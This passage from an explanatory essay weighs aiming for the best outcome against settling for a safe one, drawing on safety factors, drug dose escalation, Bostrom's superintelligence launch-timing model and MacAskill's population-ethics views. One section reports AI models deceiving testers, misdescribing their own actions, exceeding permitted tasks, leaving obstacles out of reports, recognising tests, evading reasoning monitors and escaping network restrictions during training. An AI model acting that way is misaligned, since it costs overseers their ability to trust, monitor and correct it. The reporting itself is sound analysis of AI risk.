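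Someone who favours calculation could reply that the analysis was incomplete. Suppose the estimated chance of sinking is one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the true figure is one in a hundred. The overall chance of sinking is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the original estimate. At that risk, the lifeboats would cost about $100,000 per life saved and would be well worth having.

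This reply preserves the case for calculating in principle, but it relies on invented numbers for the chance and size of the error. Hansson doubts that a calculation could accurately correct for the chance that it is wrong. In practice, then, the dispute is about whether to make a rough guess at that chance or follow a fixed rule that has worked in the past.

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is especially useful for deciding which dangers to deal with first and for judging how much a safety measure helps. In most applications, however, uncertainty prevents it from giving an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers that can't be assigned a meaningful probability. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability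 based structural design*, similarly notes that probabilities understood as degrees of belief should in principle cover every uncertainty, but that engineers still rely on other safety concepts, such as robustness.

Using a safety factor still requires judgement about the tails of the error distribution. In the aim-point model, a factor of 2 means aiming at 0.5. With a spread of 0.1, the chance of crossing the edge is then about 1 in 3.5 million if errors are normal, but about 1 in 130 if they are heavy-tailed with the same scale. The factor is reassuring mainly where engineers have used it many times on similar structures, because that use has tested it against errors they didn't foresee. A developer building something new can copy the number without getting the same protection.

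Engineers can also make a miss less harmful. Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock, so that each barrier can contain the waste if another fails. Lifeboats likewise make sinking less deadly. In the aim-point model, reducing the miss cost from 99 to 9 raises the expected value from 0.63 to 0.70 when errors are normal, and from almost nothing to 0.46 when they are heavy-tailed. Limiting the damage therefore helps most when developers can't rule out extreme errors, and they can do it without knowing the exact shape of the tail.

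## The case for waiting, testing and correcting

In the aim-point model, the best aim depends on how accurate the developer is at the time of the attempt. Accuracy often improves with testing and practice, so a developer may do better by choosing the final target later. People who favour this approach would first reduce the error, keep early results correctable, and approach any dangerous edge from the safe side.

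### Option value

Option value is the extra value of being able to choose later, with better information, instead of now. Suppose the only available target is the narrow one from the worked example, which has a 0.6 chance of success. When a miss loses 3, the attempt has an expected value of −0.6, so the developer should decline. But if a test could show in advance whether the attempt would succeed, the developer would go ahead only when the test predicted success, and the expected value would be 0.6. The option to wait for the test is therefore worth 0.6, minus any loss from the delay.

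Real tests are sometimes wrong. If the test is right 80% of the time, attempting only after a pass leads to success in 48% of all cases and a miss in 8%, for an expected value of 0.24. If it is right less than two thirds of the time, the attempt has a negative expected value even after a pass. The test is then worth nothing, because waiting for information only helps if the information could change the decision.

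Option value also depends on whether people can undo a mistake. Suppose the developer can reverse a miss soon after it happens, for a total loss of 0.2 instead of 3. Going ahead at once is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.52. A perfect test would raise this only to 0.6, and a delay that reduced that value by more than about 13% would outweigh the gain. When mistakes can be reversed with little loss, trying something is often the best way to test it. Waiting matters most before an irreversible step.

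Doing nothing can be irreversible too. A patient who puts off an operation to keep their options open may die before having it.

### When to stop waiting

In this example, the aim-point model has a miss cost of 9, and the spread starts at 0.3 and halves every five years. The last column of the table shows each plan's value today to someone who loses 5% of the value with each year of delay.

| Years waited | Spread | Expected value of the attempt | Growth rate at that point, per year | Value today |
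|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 47% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 9% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 5% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.76 | 4% | 0.46 |
| 15 | 0.038 | 0.87 | 2% | 0.41 |

The developer should wait as long as the expected value grows faster than the delay reduces it. For someone who loses 5% of the value each year, the two rates are equal after about eight years. Going ahead after five or twelve years instead would lose only about 5% of the value, so the exact date matters little. Someone who loses half the value each year should go ahead at once, because the first year of waiting raises the expected value only from 0.20 to 0.29.

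Waiting can also make an attempt worthwhile when it isn't worth making today. With a spread of 0.6, the developer would do better not to try at all than to try now. But if the spread halves every five years, a plan to try in about 13 years is worth 0.36 today.

The best wait is longest when accuracy improves at a moderate speed. For someone who loses 5% a year, the best wait is about four years if the spread halves every year, nine years if it halves every ten years, and two years if it halves every 40 years. Fast progress soon makes the attempt accurate enough, and very slow progress isn't worth waiting for.

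All of these figures hold only if accuracy improves while the developer waits. If people learn only by trying, they learn nothing by waiting, and they have to find attempts small enough that they can survive a failure.

### Raising the dose step by step

Cancer researchers do this in phase I trials, the first tests of a new drug in people. They look for the maximum tolerated dose, which they might define as the dose that would cause severe side effects in a third of patients. Too low a dose probably won't help the patient, and too high a dose may do serious harm.

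In 1998 the statisticians Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed a method called escalation with overdose control. It uses everything learned so far to estimate the chance that the next patient's dose will be above the maximum tolerated dose, and caps that chance, commonly at 25%.

The researchers first choose a lowest dose that they consider safe and estimate the probability of each possible value of the maximum tolerated dose. The first patient gets the lowest dose. After seeing whether this patient has severe side effects, they revise their probabilities using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence. The next patient gets the highest dose that the limit allows, and the process repeats until the researchers have treated the planned number of patients.

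Suppose researchers estimate the maximum tolerated dose at 350 milligrams, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of 60 milligrams. If they limit the chance of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose to 25%, the next dose is about 310 milligrams. If further results leave the estimate unchanged but cut the standard deviation to 30, the dose rises to about 330. The safety margin shrinks as the researchers learn more, just as in the aim-point model. The 25% limit is the best choice for someone who thinks each milligram above the maximum tolerated dose is three times as bad as each milligram below it.

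Babb and colleagues compared their method, overdose control, with several others in simulated trials. It gave fewer patients too much of the drug than a version of the continual reassessment method, which gives each patient the current best estimate of the right dose, and it estimated the maximum tolerated dose about as accurately. It also gave fewer patients doses that were severely toxic or too low to help than designs that raise or lower the dose by fixed rules.

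The limit applies to the overdose risk that the researchers estimate, so actual overdoses will be more common if their model of the drug is wrong. The method also relies on three features of drug trials: results come quickly, a mistake harms one patient at a time, and each result helps researchers choose the next dose. A technology that affects the whole world at once may have none of these features.

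### Viatopia and correctable systems

MacAskill's viatopia, a state from which society could guide itself towards a near-best future, applies the same approach to humanity's long-run choices. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026) describes viatopia as temporary and lists several of MacAskill's suggestions for keeping options open. Countries could make treaties explicitly temporary while nobody knows the right permanent terms. They could delay large-scale use of resources in space. They could also agree to slow the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up the development of better ones, or one country with a large enough lead could slow it alone. MacAskill says these ideas could turn out to be wrong.

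Developers face a similar choice when designing a single AI system. They could give it final values, which it would keep pursuing even if the developers changed their minds. Or they could make it correctable, so that people can stop, retrain or replace it.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system's values are good, which is worth 1, and a miss is worth −9. If the values are final, the expected value is 0.9 − 0.1 × 9, or 0. If people can correct the system and they bring half of the bad cases back to 0, the expected value is 0.45. People might also interfere with a good system by mistake, but final values would be better only if this destroyed more than half of the good system's value. If the chance of good values were 99%, a loss of more than about 4.5% would be enough. The argument for correctability is strongest while developers can't tell whether a system's values are good.

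Anthropic takes this view in the constitution it published in January 2026 for its AI model, Claude. The company writes that humanity has to avoid irrecoverable mistakes in the transition to powerful AI, but doesn't have to get everything right. For now, it asks Claude to put not undermining human oversight above its broader ethical values, in case training has left those values flawed. Claude can still object to an instruction or refuse to help with it.

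A correctable system is only as safe as the people who can correct it. If a dictator controls it, only the dictator will be able to change course. According to Brobin, MacAskill wants power over AI to be widely distributed, and also wants AI systems to have a strong moral character, partly because a takeover by such a system might still lead to a good civilisation. These aims can conflict, because the more firmly a system holds to its values, the harder it may be to correct if those values turn out to be wrong.

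### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom tries to calculate how long a delay in launching superintelligence would be worthwhile for people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that a successful launch would cut their death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, giving them about 1,400 more years of life, and that a failed launch would kill everyone immediately.

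If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance of catastrophe. This holds for any chance below about 97%. If no launch is scored 0 and a successful launch 1, the miss cost is 40/1,360, or about 0.03. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

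Bostrom then lets the launch wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed share each year. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the continuous rate at which the risk is falling. His equations imply that the best time to launch is when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The table gives the resulting waits.

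| Initial chance of catastrophe | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 36 years | 16 years | 4.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits are best only when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow. Even then, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19%.

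In this version of the model, people who would rather have benefits sooner wait longer to launch. Most of the extra life from a successful launch is centuries away, so discounting the future reduces the benefit of success much more than the loss from dying soon. Discounting by 3% a year lengthens the 9.4-year wait to about 11 years. Bostrom finds that the effect can reverse if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer.

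The best launch date also differs from person to person. If the risk starts at the same 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live ten more years would want to launch in about four months, while someone who expects to live 60 more would wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would probably favor an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and are less able to wait.

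The largest disagreement is about whether future generations count. Bostrom left them out of the paper but stresses that an all-things-considered choice of date would need to include them. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) instead compares the risk of launching with the yearly risk that something else destroys humanity. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 38 years, by which time the launch risk is just under 1%. Binder was surprised at how easily it could still be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent.

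In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does favour moving quickly to AGI, but he often recommends a pause of months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them, and then to slow as the easiest problems run out.

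Bostrom also replaces the fixed date with a policy that responds to safety tests. The model assumes that the initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. A system's chance of failing each test equals its risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. Ignoring any improvement between tests, one pass lowers the average risk to about 20% and a second lowers it to 12%, while a failure on the first test raises it to 80%. Developers following the policy launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing. Bostrom notes that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

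### A release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's safety standards, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes describing its own actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do.

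The same model was better at finishing difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep a system within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline and keep refining the model.

Cancelling a release is easy to reverse, but releasing a model is harder to reverse because withdrawing it doesn't undo what people have already done with it. The delay was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the date on its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), about seven weeks after cancelling the earlier version.

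How much the delay improved safety is less clear. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, on most tests of alignment (whether a system does what people intend). But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1. These results compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much it improved on GPT-6.1.

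OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A pass is weaker evidence if the system recognises the test. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading over time, and concludes that similar scores mean developers are losing ground. If he is right, a developer could wait and test and still be no more certain of the size of the error.

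OpenAI has also had to correct systems during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes how, on 20 September, a different OpenAI model got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training of its most capable systems. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training resumed after the company cut off the models' internet access. Two and a half hours was soon enough this time, but might not be for a system that can do serious damage in minutes.

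### Failures that allow no second attempt

Moving up in small steps is safe only if there is a warning before the edge. Suppose the edge is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, and results land exactly where the developer aims. A developer who raises the aim to 0.7 in tiny steps has a 40% chance of crossing the edge, the same chance as a developer who jumps straight to 0.7. But if problems become visible within 0.1 of the edge, a developer who starts below 0.4 and moves up by 0.05 at a time will always see them and can stop before crossing.

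Drugs often give this kind of warning, because mild side effects tend to appear at lower doses than fatal ones, but advanced AI may not. A system might behave well because people can still switch it off, and they could then learn little from its record about a system they can't switch off. The burst of progress that Bostrom expects after AGI arrives depends on researchers learning from a real system under controlled conditions. If its behaviour changes once it has more freedom, they will learn less than he hopes, and a short pause will reduce the risk by less.

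This objection weakens the case for learning by trial, but it doesn't support acting sooner. A developer who expects no warning has even more reason to improve accuracy by other means first, and not to try at all if those means fail.

### Rivals who won't wait

While a developer waits, someone else may go first. In the timing example, suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a careless rival makes the attempt, with a result worth 0 on average. This cuts the best wait from about eight years to a little over one. If the rival's attempt would be worth −1 on average, the developer should go at once, even with a spread of 0.3.

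If all rivals reason this way, they will all go early, although each would prefer that everyone waited. In the example, going at once is worth 0.20 to a developer, while a reliable agreement to wait eight years is worth 0.46 if that developer then makes the attempt. So competition is a reason to seek an agreement as well as to hurry. Binder adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Giving them better safety techniques might persuade them to launch sooner, so it wouldn't always reduce existential risk.

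Bostrom compares three ways to pause. The leading developer could use some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up, but he estimates that any lead is currently only a few months. A government could impose a moratorium, though an exemption for national security might push the work into the military. An international ban could last much longer, but without strict enforcement the work might continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries.

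### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, by Bostrom's count, or roughly 62 million a year. If a technology could prevent most of those deaths, tens of millions more people would die for every year of waiting. People who favour waiting have to argue that trying now is likely enough to fail, or that future generations matter enough, to justify those deaths.

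Delay can also close off options. Bostrom worries that a government might build a powerful control apparatus to enforce a pause and then keep it. Hardware and algorithms could continue to improve while developers were barred from building new systems, which would lead to a sudden and more dangerous jump when the pause ended. A brief pause could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Each new group of leaders may postpone the launch again if they are young and healthy enough to gain from waiting a few more decades.

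MacAskill's explicitly temporary commitments partly address the risk that a pause becomes permanent, since a pause with an end date lapses unless people renew it. But the end date can arrive while a system is still failing its tests. Bostrom's test-based policy handles that case better because it ties the end of the pause to test results rather than a date. However, the pause may never end if the required standard is too strict or nobody can design a test that would meet it. Bostrom thinks rules that allow deployment only once a system meets safety standards are better in theory than an outright ban, but he expects those standards to be difficult to specify precisely enough.

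## How much value a good-enough outcome keeps

People who would aim for the best outcome and people who would settle for less often disagree about g, the value of a good-enough outcome when the best one is worth 1. Waiting and testing can raise the chance of hitting a target, but they don't determine how much a hit is worth. In the worked example, a g below one sixth rules out the wide target, and a g of two thirds or more rules out the narrow one. Depending on their moral views, people could value common-sense utopia at more than two thirds or far less than one sixth.

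### What the number means

On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, a g of 0.5 means that the good-enough outcome is as good as a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 50% chance of extinction. Two people could agree on every detail of life in common-sense utopia, but one could value it at 0.8 and the other at close to 0 because they disagree about how much better a future could be.

If the world without the attempt is better than extinction, g is smaller. If z is the value of that world on the extinction scale and v is the value of the good-enough outcome, then g is (v − z)/(1 − z). An outcome worth 0.5 gives a g of about 0.44 when z is 0.1, but only about 0.17 when z is 0.4, because people who are already doing well gain less from it.

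Measuring value with gambles works only for someone who can compare any two prospects. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept in a footnote that this is a very substantive assumption. Someone who can't say whether a gamble is better or worse than the utopia has no single value of g.

People may also overestimate g when they picture a pleasant future. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to the hedonic treadmill, in which people expect one more success to make life nearly perfect, then achieve it and find they want something else. People who got used to common-sense utopia might likewise notice how much better things could be. This is a reason to distrust high estimates of g, but we can't derive a lower estimate from it.

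### Value in proportion to resources

On a linear view, the value of the future grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use. Each region of space adds its own value, whatever happens elsewhere. Few futures then come close to the best one, partly because doing so requires using resources on a large scale, which the society that stays near one star does not do.

The resources also have to go to the right use. Some arrangement of matter and energy must produce the most value per unit, and the best feasible future would contain as many copies of it as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this arrangement could be as large as a planet with a long history, or as small as a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If few of the likely uses produce even half as much value per unit, a future in which free and happy people fill every galaxy within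 reach could still fall short of mostly great.

Someone who holds a linear view has to accept, for example, that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. The accessible universe has about 10^22 star systems, and the utopia occupies one. Even if the utopia used its one system perfectly, the gamble would be worth about 10^17 times as much.

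Value could also grow faster than resources do. Moorhouse and MacAskill dismiss this view because it would justify accepting a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner. They also set aside views on which value grows ever more slowly but without limit, because these share most of the problems of both linear and bounded views.

### A limit on the value of the universe

On a bounded view, value can't rise above some limit. Forethought describes a version in which an outcome's value is f(T), where T is the sum of everyone's wellbeing and f rises towards a limit. Near the limit, more wellbeing adds almost nothing, so a modest future could be worth nearly as much as the best one.

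If the limit applies to the whole universe, however, it may make little difference to human choices, because there may be so many alien civilisations that humans can change the total value only slightly. A smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough distance, so Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that someone with this view should in practice choose as if value were linear, which makes the target narrow again.

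Suppose f(T) is T/(T + 1), and humanity can add either 1 unit of wellbeing or 100. If nobody else exists, the smaller contribution is worth 0.50 and the larger one 0.99, so g is about 0.5. If aliens already account for 10,000 units, g falls to about 0.01.

But this result depends on the shape of the curve. With tanh, which Forethought mentions as an example of a bounded function, g in the same case is 0.76 without the aliens and 0.86 with them. Far from zero, the slope of tanh shrinks by nearly the same proportion with every unit added, so a large background population doesn't straighten the curve. The argument for a narrow target therefore works only if the curve flattens more gradually or humanity's largest possible contribution is small compared with the distance over which the curve bends.

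If the limit applies to the whole universe, what people should do today can depend on how well distant aliens or ancient societies fared, which Forethought finds absurd. In the first example, a good-enough future is half as valuable as the best one before people learn about the aliens, but would be hardly worth having by comparison afterward.

### A limit on humanity's contribution

Someone can ignore the aliens by placing the limit only on the value that humanity adds. The limit has to be fairly low, because a very high one makes value almost linear over everything humans could achieve. This kind of view can also violate stochastic dominance, a basic principle of choice. It can require someone to rank one option above another even though the second gives at least as good a chance of reaching each possible level of total value in the universe.

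The value of a future then depends on how good and bad things combine. Someone can apply the limit to the good and the bad separately and add the results, or subtract the bad from the good first and apply the limit to what remains. Suppose x units of good are worth x/(x + 1), and x units of bad are worth −x/(x + 1). A future with ten units of good and one of bad is worth 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, by the first method and 9/10 by the second. A future with five units of good and nothing bad is worth about 0.83 by either method, so the smaller, flawless future is better by the first method but worse by the second.

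If good and bad things are added up separately, one bad star system can spoil an otherwise perfect future. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a civilisation that fills all 10^22 accessible star systems, with one part in 10^22 devoted to bad things. The same share of the world's wealth, which they put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent. The good things are worth almost 1. But if a common-sense utopia around a single star is worth 0.5, an equally bad system subtracts 0.5, and if the utopia is worth 0.8, the bad system leaves only 0.2. This is because a low limit on value makes the first good star system count for a great deal, and a symmetrical view gives the first bad one the same weight. The target is narrow because people would have to eliminate practically everything bad.

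A lower limit on value is also hard to defend. In an example from Forethought, the solar system is about to become a hell, and people could build a machine that would either painlessly end civilisation first or make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, they should build the machine only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. But someone who thinks the original hell is already 99% of the way to the lower limit would build it even if that chance were just over 1%. Without a lower limit, adding up goods and bads separately makes the target even narrower, because a smaller amount of suffering is enough to outweigh any amount of good.

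Joint adding under a low limit widens the range of futures that count as mostly-great. A future can contain a lot of suffering and still come close to the limit, as long as it contains far more good. But a tiny change can also make an enormous difference to a future's value. Suppose a million galaxies are full of misery, and just enough happy galaxies exist to balance them. The total is worth 0, the same as extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would make this future mostly-great.

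If joint adding has no lower limit, it can also imply that it would be better for humanity to go extinct. Forethought points out that common-sense utopia would be close to the upper limit, while suffering could spread to all 10^22 star systems. The worst future would then be over 10^22 times as bad as the best one is good. Anyone who gave that future more than a 1 in 10^22 chance would have to expect survival to do more harm than good, unless they thought aliens would otherwise settle the same region and do worse.

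Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a small and implausible group of views makes the target wide. The group's small size is weak evidence, because counting the possible views doesn't show how likely each one is. Their case rests on what the views imply, and every view they consider has at least one consequence that most people would reject. Someone who finds the gambles of the linear view hardest to accept could reasonably keep a high g and put up with the galaxies that balance out.

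### Two options compared

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options to show how much depends on these views. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

The next table uses their illustrative values for three views. The best future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. The near-best future also counts as 1, and the dystopia counts as the worst feasible future.

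| | Linear | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |
| Safety-focused option | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Upside-focused option | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999 |

On the linear view, the safety-focused option gets nearly all its value from the 5% chance of a near-best future, because the 90% chance of common-sense utopia adds almost nothing. On both bounded views, most of the option's value comes from the utopia. If the worst future is worth −1, the safety-focused option is better than the upside-focused one only when common-sense utopia is worth more than about 0.61.

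How bad we assume dystopia to be can also change which option is better. On the linear view, the upside-focused option stops being better once the worst future is more than 6.5 times as bad as the best is good. The draft estimate mentioned earlier, that bad things count four to ten times as much as good ones, spans that threshold. On the bounded views, the safety-focused option is better however mild the dystopia is. Even if dystopia were no worse than extinction, the upside-focused option would score 0.70.

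### Uncertainty between moral views

Someone who isn't sure which view is correct could average the three columns, weighting each by how likely they think that view is. But this requires a common scale, and 0 and 1 are only convenient end points for each view, like Amsterdam and Cardiff in the holiday example. The gap between extinction and the best future might matter far more if the linear view is true than if a bounded one is.

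We can set a common scale by assuming that some gap in value is equally large on every view. The table shows the results for someone who thinks the three views are equally likely. Each row has its own units, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Gap assumed to be equal | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best future | 0.53 | −333 | Safety-focused |
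| Worst future to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 | Upside-focused |
| Worst future to best future | 0.27 | 0.33 | Upside-focused |
| Matched in pairs | 167 | 1,667 | Upside-focused |

The last row compares the views two at a time. Suffering counts in proportion to its amount on both the linear view and the view bounded only above, so it's natural to put the worst future at −10,000 on both. This multiplies every value on the linear view by 10,000, including the best future's. The two bounded views treat good futures the same way, so the best future stays at 1 on both.

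Small differences in confidence can then determine which option is favoured. Under the first method, about 1 in 5,000 confidence in the view bounded only above is enough to favour the safety-focused option, if the other two views share the rest equally. When the views are matched in pairs, about 8% confidence in the linear view is enough to favour the upside-focused option.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first three methods because they depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humans could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under the first method, someone who learned this would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its previous influence, even over choices on Earth that the discovery didn't affect.

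Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more plausible to stretch or shrink each view until its values vary equally over a fixed range of outcomes, a method called variance normalisation. In their calculation, this makes the safety-focused option only slightly better than the other. Both this method and matching in pairs make the gap between extinction and the best future larger on the linear view than on the bounded ones. They therefore think the linear view should usually have the most influence when every option is better than extinction, which favours the narrow target. They note a possible objection, which is that a linear view allows for universes where people could create far more value than in this one, so perhaps it should have most of its influence there and very little here.

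Forethought identifies a more general danger in giving more weight to views that put more at stake. Someone who considers a view on which the best uses of resources are a thousand times as valuable as most others should also consider views on which they are 100,000 times and ten billion times as valuable. Each more extreme view has more influence than the last, unless the person's confidence falls by a factor of 100 at the first step and 100,000 at the second. If the series continues this way, the average across these views has no finite value.

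### Evidence on how good the best could be

A future that used all its resources in ordinary good ways could still have a low g if the best uses are far better. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that he meant it literally, but take such remarks as a sign that some experiences are much better than others.

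The survey mentioned earlier tried to measure such differences. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose that the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. In 2019 they recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 97 responses after removing likely bots. For both pleasure and pain, the median respondent's most intense experience was twice as intense as their second most intense. In simulations, a heavy-tailed distribution of experiences fitted the answers better than a bell curve.

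Just under seven doublings make a factor of 100, and ten make a factor of about 1,000. But the survey covered only the top two experiences, and in a heavy-tailed distribution the gap at the top is usually the largest. The respondents' ratings also conflict with the ratios they gave. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their worst pain 9.1 on average and their second worst 7.7, a ratio of about 1.2. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people squeeze a wide range of experience into the top of the scale, but they accept that people may instead exaggerate when asked for a ratio.

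Research on perception gives some evidence against such a wide range. Under a Weber-Fechner law, perceived intensity grows with the logarithm of the physical stimulus. If each doubling of brightness adds one step of perceived brightness, a lamp 1,000 times as bright looks only about ten steps brighter. Perception of light, sound and weight roughly follows such a law, and Forethought cites some evidence that pleasant feelings do too. But even if the law holds within each kind of experience, some kinds could be far better than others. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, and either could be many times better than eating ice cream.

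Forethought also offers two imaginary choices, and in both, one option is ten years that are all as good as the best moments of your life so far. In the first choice, the alternative is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. In the second, it is three days of the best possible experience, then neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Forethought thinks the ten years at your life's best are intuitively better, or at least not clearly worse. Someone who prefers them in the first choice values the best possible experience at no more than 1,000 times the best moments of their life. In the second choice, the limit is about 1,200 times.

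These choices use the best moments of a person's life as the comparison, and most good experiences are worse than that. If the best possible experience were 200 times as good as those moments, and those moments were ten times as good as an ordinary pleasant hour, the best possible experience would be 2,000 times as good as the ordinary hour, yet the guaranteed ten years would still be better. People may also be unable to imagine the best possible experience. There was little evolutionary pressure to make great joy as intense as great pain, because an animal can lose its whole future in minutes but can rarely gain as much so quickly. Minds with a different history might be capable of much greater joy.

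For these reasons, Forethought remains undecided about whether the best uses are at least 1,000 times as valuable as typical good ones. Most of the evidence also assumes that only experience matters. If wellbeing means getting what you want, the answer depends on how we compare the strength of different beings' desires. If knowledge or beauty is good in itself, it's unclear how anyone could tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is 1,000 times as valuable as enjoying a sunset.

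Someone choosing a target may not need to know whether the factor is as large as a thousand. In the worked example, where the same resources are available either way, any factor above six rules out the wide target, but a factor of three does not. The survey, the laws of perception and the imaginary choices are too imprecise to distinguish a factor of three from a factor of ten.

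## Whether coming closer to the target always helps

More accurate attempts hit their target more often, but many attempts miss however carefully people make them. When an attempt is going to miss, getting more of it right doesn't always reduce the harm. If two flaws partly cancel each other, removing only one can make things worse. And if a safety measure keeps a dangerous system running longer, the system may do more damage when it fails.

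### Two flaws that cancel

Suppose a single company makes a product that pollutes a river. It can sell Q units at a price of 10 − Q. Each unit costs the company 2 to make and does 4 worth of harm to people downstream, which the company doesn't pay for, so the full cost of a unit is 6. The best output is 4 units, because buyers value any further unit at less than 6. Welfare, meaning the buyers' benefit minus all the costs, is 4Q − Q²/2, which is 8 when Q is 4.

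The company's profit is 8Q − Q², which is also largest at 4 units. It restricts output only to keep the price up, but this happens to limit the pollution to the best level. The table shows what happens if a government introduces competition, taxes each unit by the harm it does, or does both.

| Policy | Units sold | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax | 4 | 8 |
| Competition, no tax | 8 | 0 |
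| Monopoly, tax of 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Competition, tax of 4 | 4 | 8 |

Competition alone drives the price down to 2, and the harm from the extra pollution cancels the whole benefit of the product. The tax alone makes the monopoly cut output that was already at the right level. Each reform corrects a real flaw but does harm without the other.

Whether fixing one flaw helps depends on the size of the flaw that remains. If the pollution did less than 2 of harm per unit, competition would raise welfare even without a tax. With a harm of 1, it would raise welfare from 20 to 24, out of a possible 24.5.

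### The theory of second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that this problem is very general. Wiens (2019) sets out their proof in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*. Suppose people want to maximise some value F, which depends on several quantities, and a limit G means that more of one quantity leaves less of another. At the best point, every pair of quantities i and n meets the condition

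Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ.

The left side is the rate at which people could swap the two quantities without changing the total value. The right side is the rate at which they can turn one into the other within the limit. If the rates differed, people could gain by shifting from one quantity to the other.

Suppose something prevents one pair from meeting its condition. Lipsey and Lancaster added this obstacle as a second constraint and solved the problem again. Each of the other conditions gained an extra factor, which equals 1 only in special cases, so the best remaining option usually breaks conditions that people could still meet.

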